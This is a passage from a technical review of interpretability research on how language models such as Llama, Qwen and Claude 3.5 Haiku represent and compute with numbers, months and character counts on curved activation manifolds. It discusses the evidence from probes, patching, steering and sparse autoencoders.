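A model could do arithmetic with the weekday ring whether the ring is continuous or consists of seven separate states. To find out whether it does, researchers have to distinguish three claims: that a probe can decode the day from the activation, that changing the activation changes the answer, and that the operation producing the answer uses the ring's shape. Engels and colleagues' interventions showed that the ring affects the answer, but not that the model calculates with the ring's shape.

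### Addition on a helix

The most detailed case for a model that computes with a manifold comes from ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the activation at the token for a number a is close to

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

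where C is a matrix fitted to the activations. With a single period T, this formula describes an ordinary helix, which circles around while rising along a line. With four periods, it describes a line combined with four circles.

On such circles, adding numbers means adding angles. In 38 + 27, for example, 38 is at 8/10 of a turn on the period-10 circle and 27 is at 7/10. These add up to one and a half turns, which ends at the position shared by all numbers ending in 5. On the period-100 circle, 38/100 and 27/100 of a turn add up to 65/100, the position of 65. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name taken from earlier work on small networks trained for modular addition.

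To test whether the helix contains the information GPT-J needs for addition, they ran the model on one sum and replaced the activation at the first number with the helix's approximation of the activation for a different number. They then measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. The table compares this increase with the increases from inserting the new number's whole activation or only its first nine principal components.

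| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

On addition, a nine-term polynomial reached only 3.09, and a helix fitted with the numbers in random order had no relevant effect. So the result depends on the periodic shape. But the helix did worse than the principal components on the last three tasks, which suggests that the activation contains other information about the number and that some tasks rely on it.

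Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. At some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b described the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did. The inputs to the most important neurons were also periodic in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods.

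GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%, so the last digit was usually right. Forgetting to carry would also make answers 10 too low, but these errors were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

The evidence is weakest for the step that combines the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum. The model could perform this rotation using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the model. A lookup table could also map the two helices to the third. The helix for the sum fit less well in Llama 3.1 8B, and they think that model may use additional methods.

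### Adding months as if they were numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B computes "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and only later converting 14 to February. A model that adds numbers on circles might be expected to use the circle of months instead, rotating August by half a turn to reach February.

Llama's accuracy is evidence against it adding months by rotating around a circle. With a rotation, four months after November would be no harder to compute than four months after January. But Llama answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, and only 55% when the answer fell in a later year. Larger offsets explain part of this gap, but it remains when the offset is at most 12 months. Of those 144 questions, 66 have answers within the same year. Llama answered all 66 correctly and,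 by inference, about 52 of the other 78.

Feucht and colleagues located the addition with interchange interventions. They used distributed alignment search to find small subspaces of the last token's activation that carry the starting month, the offset or the answer. For example, they copied the starting-month subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If the subspace carries only the starting month, the model should answer "December". They did the same for weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain addition. The table shows the interchange intervention accuracy in layer 18, before and after its MLP.

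| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, as expected if this MLP combines the month and the offset. The search may have fit peculiarities of the prompts, because there were only about 190 month questions and the test pairs reused them. The patches between tasks don't have this weakness.

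Feucht and colleagues ran the model on a month question and copied its layer-18 activity in the answer subspace into a plain addition prompt. When the question was "six months after August", the model completed the addition with 14 (8 + 6). It gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high (such as 114), and it never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers. Both sums would have the same position on a circle of 12 months, so the layer-18 state can't be just that position.

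The reverse patch also worked. Inserting the state from "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model answer "February", and for months the success rate was about as high as the model's normal accuracy. When the model answered a month question wrongly, patching the state from that question into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum (30 for "twenty months after October") in 63% of cases. Llama can apparently add correctly and then fail to convert the result to a month.

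Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circle of months directly, among the first five principal components. They found it at the month's token throughout the model, but at the last token they couldn't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition. The search could have missed a small circle outside those components, but such a circle would not explain why 3 and 15 behave differently.

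Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama along a weekday curve at the last token in layer 28. The timing suggests that the model uses this curve to represent the answer rather than to compute it.

### The circles that Llama does use

Llama still computes with circles, but they have the periods it uses for ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition prompts to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for many periods. The probes worked well for periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and they detected the same circles in the month, weekday and hour tasks. For a sum of 14, the period-2 feature indicates an even number, and the period-5 and period-10 circles both indicate a remainder of 4. A sum of 4 gives the same results, so the model also needs longer periods to tell 14 (February) from 4 (April).

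To test whether these circles affect the answer, Feucht and colleagues steered the layer-18 activation towards a chosen sum n. For each period, they measured the activation's distance r from the centre of the circle and moved it to

10r · (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

On average, the answers followed the chosen sum, even though the probes had not been trained on month questions. But the factor of 10 puts the activation far outside its usual range. Results also varied between prompts, and steering mostly failed for "three months after January". So later layers respond to these circles when the signal is very strong, but the experiment gives little evidence of how much those layers depend on the circles at normal strength.

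The neurons provide stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of its total, whose output lies largely in the addition task's answer subspace. The table shows accuracy for offsets within one cycle when they set either these neurons or all the others in the MLP to zero.

| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons | Chance |
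|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

Removing 28 neurons did far more damage than removing the other 14,000 or so. These 28 neurons fall into groups, and the neurons in each group fire with the same period and write to the circle with that period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to a vector that points to the position of 22 on the period-5 circle.

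These neurons may also perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. In Llama, a neuron's activity is the product of two quantities, each computed from a separate weighted sum of the activation's entries. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons respond mainly to the starting hour in one sum and mainly to the offset in the other. Multiplying the two quantities gives the kind of product that the trigonometric identity requires. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the neurons use this multiplication, but they don't show that the neurons compute the identity exactly.

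The account fits weekdays less well than months. Patches from weekday questions into addition gave sums that were 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. The neuron results show that weekday questions depend on the same mechanism, but the exact sum the model computes is uncertain.

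They also did not test other models or study how this model turns 14 into February. The circle of months might help with that conversion or with reading the starting month.

### Comparing numbers along straight directions

Finding the larger of two numbers requires only their order, which a line can represent. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The activations for the first number lie along a curve, but the model can compare the numbers using positions along straight directions.

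At layer 14, an attention head copies the size of the first number to the second number's token and adds it to what is already there. The two sizes then occupy different directions, v₁ and v₂, in a shared plane:

x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

The functions f₁ and f₂ rise roughly with the logarithm of the number. A straight line through the plane separates the cases in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is. Neurons in layer 14 first compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 then combine these results into an overall comparison. When Hindupur and colleagues froze 12 of these neurons, patching the plane had much less effect.

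Their interchange interventions changed which of the two numbers the model picked but left the numbers themselves unchanged. For instance, they might run the model on 3 and 10 and insert the size of 60 at the position of the 3. The model then answers "3" because it treats the first number as the larger one. The table shows how often the answer began with the predicted digit.

| What they replaced | First number changed | Second number changed |
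|---|---|---|
| Whole activation at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% | – |
| One direction at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0% | – |
| Whole activation at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 98.0% |
| v₂ alone, layer 13 | 0% | 79.0% |
| The plane of v₁ and v₂, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole activation at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

The first two rows call for caution. Hindupur and colleagues found that single direction by searching for an effect on the output, and it succeeded where replacing the whole activation failed. Makelov and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-2 when a patch worked through a pathway that the model didn't normally use. The plane at layer 14 is better evidence because replacing it had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation. The direction v₂ is also less suspect because it is simply the first principal component.

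Replacing the whole activation also carries over information that the comparison doesn't need. In one example, the model saw 71 and 52, and the inserted activation came from 89. The model answered "59", combining the first digit of 52 with the last digit of 89, when the whole activation was replaced, and "52" when only v₂ was. This second patch gave the activation the size of one number and the other features of another. No real number produces that combination, yet the comparison came out as predicted.

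Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer. The model may have other ways to compare numbers, and the result may not extend to concepts without a natural order, such as places on a circle.

### One component for order and another for identity

A smaller model can show why a curve might contain a useful straight direction. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a network with one attention layer to output the largest number so far in a sequence. Each number i from 1 to 1,000 has a learned vector E_i with 128 entries. When the latest number is q, the attention to an earlier number k increases with the inner product E_q · E_k. The network's answer is then the number j whose output vector U_j has the largest inner product with the result.

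Suppose the largest number so far is m and the latest number, q, is smaller. The network can pick out m only if E_q · E_m is larger than E_q · E_q, which requires E_m to be longer than E_q. The shortest vectors that achieve a given margin all lie on one ray from the origin, with those for larger numbers farther out, so E_i = a_i p for a single direction p.

This arrangement is ideal for comparing two numbers, but the model couldn't use it to output the one that wins the comparison. The score for answer j would be a_i (p · U_j), and since a_i is always positive, the same answer would score highest for every number. The vectors therefore need a second component that identifies the number. A straight line that misses the origin would provide one, so the vectors don't have to lie on a curve.

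In the trained network, the first principal component explained 70% of the variance in the vectors and ordered the numbers almost perfectly. It also accounted for nearly all of the variation in attention scores. The remaining dimensions formed a curve and determined which number the network output.

Hindupur, Fel and Ba tested this division by replacing one component of a number with the same component of a larger number. Giving 300 the order component of 900 should make the network keep choosing the position of the 300 even after a 500 appears, but still report "300". Giving 300 the other component of 900 instead should make the network report "900" until the 500 appears, and then "500".

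| Component taken from the larger number | Position still chosen after a number in between appears | Larger number reported while the position holds the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Order direction | 40% | under 1% |
| Everything else | under 3% | 92% |
| Whole vector | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The effects are clearly separate, although 40% is far from complete. When the competing numbers were close together, the altered position usually received the most attention, but not enough to determine the output. In another version of the test, the order component made the network report a smaller decoy number in 87% of cases. Patches along other directions had no such effect, but this control is weak because those patches were much smaller, averaging 1.1 or 2.2 in size compared with 12.5.

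In the same network, a linear probe predicted the number with an R² of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the order direction. Despite the probe's accuracy, its direction would therefore have been a poor choice for changing the comparison.

Which component exists also depends on how the network computes attention scores. Hindupur, Fel and Ba trained another network whose scores depended on the distance between vectors instead of their inner product. It still reached 96.3% accuracy, but it had no order direction, and the first principal component explained only 2.7% of the variance.

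### Whole manifolds and their parts

Hindupur, Fel and Ba describe two views of such results. On the "crystal-like" view, the manifold is a single object, and interventions have to respect its geometry. On the "clay-like" view, each operation uses some part of the manifold, and researchers can change that part without preserving the rest.

The crystal-like view is most convincing where an operation transforms the whole shape. When Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, it rotates one curve to line it up with another, and changing a single coordinate could spoil the alignment. Manifold steering also supports this view, because cutting across the weekday ring made the output jump between distant days. In practice, staying on the manifold also reduces the risk of unexpected effects, because an experimenter rarely knows every later operation that will use an activation, and those operations were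 trained only on activations that real text produces.

The case for the clay-like view starts from how transformers work. Apart from an overall rescaling, a neuron in an MLP depends only on one or two weighted sums of the activation's entries. An attention head depends on more of these sums, but still far fewer than the activation has entries. No component has to use the whole curve, and changes in directions that a component doesn't read don't affect it. The experiments that combined parts of two numbers in one activation confirmed this, as the comparisons still came out as predicted.

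The clay-like view is the better starting point for a transformer, but a part can itself be curved. In the helix, a researcher can change the period-5 circle without changing the period-2 feature, because different neurons handle them. But the circle's sine and cosine have to change together, because changing only the cosine would usually move the activation to a point that matches no number. For addition, the smallest part worth preserving is therefore a circle, while for comparison it is a line.

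### Training a model towards a shape

If a model computes with certain circles in its activations, making them more regular might make it more accurate. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using Llama 3.1 8B and month questions with offsets of up to 95 months. They trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, only to move the average activation for each starting month and offset towards evenly spaced points on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The training did not use the model's answers.

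Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly more than the 71.9% that Todd and colleagues achieved by training on correct answers. Both adapters were trained only on sums up to 24. On a second task, breaking lines of text at a fixed width, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3 with geometric training and to 4.6 with ordinary training.

Todd and colleagues tested whether blurred circles had caused the errors by patching the improved positions on the circles into the original model. Accuracy rose only to 37.3%, no better than after patching a random subspace of the same size. For line breaking, the error fell only to 12.9 characters. However, patching the 16 directions in which the original and trained models differed most recovered most of the gain on months.

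Most of the improvement therefore came from changes outside the circles that the training targeted. Todd and colleagues think their results support the earlier accounts of how the model does these tasks. The results do show that the circles are connected closely enough to the computation to guide training. But any target that kept months and offsets distinct might have helped, so attributing the gain to these periods requires comparing them with circles of other periods, such as 7 or 12.

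### Moving an operation from one cycle to another

Many concepts form rings, so a model could use one operation on all of them. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with questions that required moving one or two steps forwards or backwards in a cycle. Seven kinds of cycle passed their checks, including weekdays, months, clock positions and musical notes. For each, they found a circle in the activations and a small set of neurons in one layer that mattered for the task.

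The sets had little in common, with a median overlap of 0.122 (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one). At that level, two sets of 100 neurons would share about 22.

Desai and Pendharkar then ran the model on one task, switched off the neurons belonging to another task, and replaced their activity with activity from a run on that other task. For a question about one day after Wednesday, the replacement might come from a question about one month after April, since April is about as far through the year as Wednesday is through the week. They measured how much of the lost preference for the correct answer this restored, where 1 means all of it. Replacements from questions with the same move as the original restored 0.651 more than replacements from questions with a different move.

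Both kinds of replacement came from tasks with a ring, so the presence of a ring did not determine whether the transfer worked. Success depended on the size and direction of the step. This doesn't show that the neurons rotate the ring, since they might carry an instruction such as "next item" in a form unrelated to the circle. Desai and Pendharkar also estimated how each set of neurons moved activations around its circle, but the similarity of these movements barely correlated with how well the transfer worked (0.031). The measure may be too crude, because it covers only two dimensions and one layer. Another reason for caution is that only three of the seven neuron sets met the original standard on new prompts.

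The two studies used different models and chose neurons differently, which may explain why the overlap was small in Qwen when Llama had 28 shared neurons. Qwen's task also never required moving more than two steps, and counting to the next day may not require addition.

### Naming the operation before testing the shape

A claim that a model uses a geometry should name an operation, and the experiment should test which component of the activation that operation reads. "Llama uses the circle of months" is too vague to test, but "Llama adds six months by rotating the circle half a turn" implies that sums of 3 and 15 leave the model in the same state. Feucht and colleagues found that they don't. If Qwen compares numbers only by their positions along v₁ and v₂, changing the rest of the activation should not affect the comparison. This held in the small network, where such a change affected order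 in under 3% of cases, but the experiments in Qwen changed only the positions along v₁ and v₂.

For the weekday ring, the step that most needs testing is the conversion from a day to a number. In Llama, the ring appears at the day's token, and the last token holds a sum by layer 18. Researchers could move only the ring position from Monday to Thursday at an early layer, then patch the last token's layer-18 state into an addition prompt to reveal the sum. If the conversion uses the ring, the sum should rise by 3. They could also keep the ring position fixed and replace the rest of the activation with Thursday's. If the sum rises by 3 only in this second test, the number comes from somewhere else, and the ring at that token plays little part in the arithmetic.

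## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters on a curved manifold

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model trained on them has to predict newlines as well as words. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts these newlines. Their work is the most complete account of a language model computing with a manifold, and for each step it describes a shape and an operation that acts on it.

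One prompt given to Claude 3.5 Haiku has lines of at most 50 characters, and its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. People can see how much room is left on a line, but the model's input is a list of token numbers, which doesn't include the tokens' lengths. The model therefore has to count the characters since the last newline, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet produced.

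Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability by the third line.

### Adding up token lengths

Each token enters the first layer as a fixed vector that contains information about the token's length. Five attention heads in that layer turn these lengths into a rough count. Each head attends to the last newline at the start of a line and spreads its attention over recent tokens after a few more tokens, so attention to the newline indicates that the line is still short.

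For example, one head attends to the newline for about four tokens, and during that time its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. By about eight tokens into the line, its attention has left the newline completely, and its output favours a count of about 40. The output shifts to lower counts when the tokens the head attends to are shorter than average, and to higher counts when they are longer. Other heads follow the same pattern, but their attention leaves the newline earlier or later.

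The output of each first-layer head lies almost on a straight line. The curve appears only when the outputs add up in the residual stream. Together, the five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. Classifiers trained on the activations after the second layer are still typically off by five characters. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this part of the analysis because the attention heads affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs do.

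### Why the curve ripples

The 150 centroids form a twisting curve in six dimensions rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 after the second layer. To show what the extra dimensions provide, the table gives how far apart neighbouring counts can be if no vector is longer than 1. For simplicity, the curves are closed and all their waves are the same size.

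| Arrangement of 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Circle plus a wave that goes round twice | 4 | 0.066 |
| The same plus a wave that goes round three times | 6 | 0.090 |
| A separate direction for each count | 150 | 1.41 |

With six dimensions, neighbouring counts are almost seven times as far apart as on a line, so noise is less likely to make one look like another. Giving each count its own direction would work far better, but it would take 150 dimensions.

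The disadvantage of the rippled curve is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. In the six-dimensional example, the cosine similarity between two counts falls to −0.44 when they are 31 apart, then rises to slightly above zero at 53. Gurnee and colleagues found such rebounds in Haiku's centroids and call the pattern ringing. They attribute it to compressing an ideal arrangement, in which each count is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the slow waves and drops the fast ones, which produces the rebounds. They also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracting its near neighbours and repelling the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve.

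Similarity alone can produce such waves, as it did for the weekday circle, so evidence that the model computes with the curve has to come from how the attention heads use it.

### Turning one curve against another

Haiku represents the line width on a second curve at the newline tokens. An attention head can compare this width with the character count at the current token. It multiplies the activation at the current token by one matrix to get a query, and the activation at the newline by another to get a key. The larger the inner product of the query and key, the more the head attends to the newline.

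In the simplest case, the count i and the width k lie on circles at the angles 2πi/150 and 2πk/150. If the head's matrices also turn the count forward by the angle for ε characters, the inner product is

cos(2π(i + ε − k)/150)

The inner product is largest when k − i = ε, so the peak comes when ε characters are left, whatever the line width. The ripples make the peak sharper. Ten characters from the peak, the inner product is 91% of its maximum on a single circle, but 63% on the six-dimensional curve in the table.

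Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, that align character counts with line widths. They trained a separate probe for every count and every width, and compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between a count and a width was never much above 0.25. After they applied one boundary head's matrices, the similarity reached almost 1, and each count matched a width slightly larger than itself. The matrices of a random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

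This result is better evidence that the arrangement matters than swapping centroids would be. If both curves occupy about six dimensions, a linear map between them has only 36 adjustable numbers, far too few to match 150 arbitrarily placed counts with 150 arbitrarily placed widths. Even an orderly curve isn't always enough, because most strongly curved shapes have no linear map that slides them along themselves. Gurnee and colleagues note this, and add that a curve made of waves does have such a map.

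A single boundary head can't measure the space left, because the first one the researchers examined gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters to go. From this and the geometric account, they predicted that there must be other boundary heads, a prediction that could have failed. They found that boundary heads usually come in groups of about three, each with a different offset. Each head's output again lies nearly on a line, but the sum of the outputs is a curve in two dimensions, where each number of remaining characters has a distinct position.

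Gurnee and colleagues also argue that a one-dimensional count could not support this comparison, because the inner product of two positions on a line is their product, which has no peak where the two match. This argument holds for attention scores, but Qwen compares numbers along straight directions by first copying one number to the other's token. A model could therefore compare a count to a width without using a curve. The need to keep 150 counts distinguishable is a better explanation of the curvature.

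### Deciding whether the next word fits

About 90% of the way through the network, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The curves for both quantities are almost straight, perhaps because they only need to cover about 15 characters. The model should start a new line when the word is longer than the space left. If the two quantities are plotted on separate axes, a straight boundary separates these cases from the rest, so a single weighted sum is enough to decide whether to break the line.

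To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found the boundary from average activations and applied it to individual tokens in real text. A token that should precede a newline scored higher than one that should not in 91% of random pairs (an AUC of 0.91). Some of the errors come from Haiku's prediction of the next word rather than from the boundary.

The boundary is probably not the whole mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues expect some further process for words that span several tokens. They also checked whether Haiku simply gives the newline the probability of every word that is too long to fit, and it does not appear to.

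### Interventions and misleading characters

Gurnee and colleagues set the count subspace to zero in one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, but changed little elsewhere. Setting a random subspace of the same size to zero had no comparable effect.

They also changed the count in the aluminum prompt. In three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count, at both the last token and the one before it. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to control whether the model predicted a newline. A similar swap in the two dimensions for the space left on the line also worked. These swaps show that the subspaces carry the count and the space left, but they don't test the shape of the curve, for the same reason as with the weekday centroids.

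A more unusual test came from the counting heads' behavior in diffs, a file format programmers use to list changes to code. In diffs, the string "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count, and some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to "@@" instead. If these heads set the starting point of the count, "@@" should also disrupt counting in ordinary prose.

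When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, the counting heads attended to it and Haiku no longer predicted the newline correctly. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. The newline had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt and remained the most likely token with most of the strings. The few strings that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have a larger effect.

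When Haiku was asked directly which of two lines was shorter, inserting "@@" also made it choose the wrong line, unless the text after "@@" was longer than the other line. This exception suggests that "@@" made Haiku measure the line from that point, rather than merely disrupting the comparison.

This test changes a stored value through the pathway that normally updates it, as stimulating the shift neurons does in the fly. It supports the account of how the count starts, but a model that used the same heads and stored the count along a straight line would make the same mistake. A more precise version would insert "@@" at many positions and check whether the line break always moves by the number of characters before the "@@".

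### Place cells and the sparse features

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by first looking at the sparse features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of the crosscoder's 10 million features respond to the character count, each over a limited range. At the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, for example, one feature that responds to about 35 to 55 characters and another that responds to about 45 to 65 are both active.

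The firing ranges of a rat's place cells overlap in the same way along a track. Haiku's ranges also widen at higher counts, as they do in the brain's representation of number. The boundary heads are similar to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall.

However, a place cell is a physical part of the brain, while a sparse feature comes from a second network, whose training can produce overlapping ranges even if the model has none. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from a plain circle. The autoencoders divided the circle into overlapping arcs, one per feature, although the data contained no such divisions. Overlapping ranges among Haiku's features are therefore weak evidence that the model itself has anything like place cells. The heads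 are a better comparison because they are parts of the model and also divide up the range of distances.

### Two descriptions of one object

The ten features and the curve describe the same activations. For most counts, two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strengths indicate a position between them on the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks at the features' directions.

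A boundary head is simpler to describe in terms of curves, as one rotation, than in terms of features, as a long list of interactions between count features and width features. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature description a "complexity tax". But they doubt they would have found the curves without the features. Their early attempts with probes and patching failed, partly because they had not realised that the model represents the count and the line width separately.

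Describing a curve with features may also waste features. Michaud and colleagues worry that a large autoencoder could keep dividing a common curve into finer pieces instead of learning rare concepts. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts because most of the other features went to a single manifold. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of adding features to a manifold runs out. In the simulations, the benefit ran out early when points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, as the points of the weekday ring do.

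In Haiku, dictionaries of three sizes divided the count into similar ranges, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the problem doesn't occur there. They did find a few features with the same range of counts but different preferred line widths.

### How well sparse autoencoders recover manifolds

Haiku's ten tidy features may be an unusually favourable case. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Usha Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. In capture, a few features span the subspace that contains the curve, and they are active everywhere on the curve. In shattering, each feature covers its own region of the curve, with little overlap. In dilution, a mixture of the two, many partly redundant features are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

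Researchers first tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and tori. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best when they could use about four features at once. They shattered the manifolds when they could use fewer and diluted them when they could use more. The researchers then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many features it took to reconstruct the manifolds of concepts such as colour, temperature and years. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. In the manifold for years, some features responded to a particular final digit, so they were active every ten years, while others responded to a particular decade.

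This makes manifolds hard to find from a list of features. Engels and colleagues had searched for circles by grouping features with similar directions, but features that cover opposite sides of a curve can point in very different directions, and so can features that span its subspace. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped features by which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. In a small comparison, using three known manifolds with three features each, this method separated the manifolds clearly and grouping by direction did not. It also found a new structure in Llama related to measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard such grouping as an unreliable workaround until there are methods that look for manifolds directly.

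### Comparison with the fly's wiring diagram

The account of Haiku includes the exact strengths of the connections, which are missing from the fly's wiring diagram. Gurnee and colleagues used the boundary heads' weights to predict how each head would respond as the line filled up, and recordings of the heads' attention matched the prediction.

The wiring diagram is better at showing which other components are connected. Gurnee and colleagues chose which attention heads to study by following the strongest influences on particular predictions, and they analysed only the first two layers in detail for counting, so other components may contribute. They do not report how much of Haiku's performance the named heads explain. Most of the curves are also averages over many tokens, while the count at any one token is noisy.

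It is unclear how Haiku determines the line width. It might use the longest line so far, or an average of recent lines that gives more weight to the latest. It is also unclear how the model handles uncertainty about its count, documents in which the width changes, or several possible next words of different lengths. Gurnee and colleagues relied entirely on features to explain how the model chooses the next word, and have no geometric description of that step.

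Inferring the line width may be a large part of the difficulty in placing line breaks, at least for weaker models. Todd and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B placed line breaks 33 characters off on average when it had seen only one to three earlier lines, compared with 13.5 overall. If counting were the main problem, seeing more lines would probably not help so much.

### The same curve in open models

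Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the curve in open models. A replication, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested how well models predicted the newlines. The largest GPT-2 model got 19.7% of them right, while the smaller Pythia-410m got 63.8%. T-Tech suggests that differences in training data explain the gap.

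| Model | Best layer for the count | R² of a linear probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

In the better models, the centroids follow a smooth helix, which needs fewer dimensions than the curve in Haiku and is clearest in later layers. T-Tech also reports that the helix completes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. As with other smooth series, PCA alone could have produced this wave, with a period set by the range of the data. Wrapping the text at 75 characters would show whether the period comes from the model or from PCA.

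T-Tech's evidence is correlational, but Todd and colleagues showed that the count affects Llama's output. When they removed the three leading directions of the curve in layer 5, the line-breaking error rose sharply, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. Neither study looked for boundary heads, so the results from open models support the curve and its causal effect but not the rotation.

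### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitudes

If curves like this are a general solution to counting, they should appear in other tasks. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested several ordered quantities in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. For each quantity, they trained a probe and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the centroids.

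| Quantity | Values | Probe on new data | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 0–10 | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Column in a table | 0–8 | 98–100% correct | 1 |
| Indentation of Python code | 0–5 | 94–95% correct | 2–3 (1 in some Qwen layers) |
| Row in a table | 0–14 | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 0–8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar interpret the brackets and columns as replicating Haiku's curve. But a rippled curve like Haiku's needs several components. If one component is enough, the centroids lie almost on a straight line or most of them are in the same place. The brackets fit the second case, at least in the smaller Gemma model, where the centroids for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 stood apart. The bracket probe was also at least 99% accurate on its training data, so it had mostly memorised examples.

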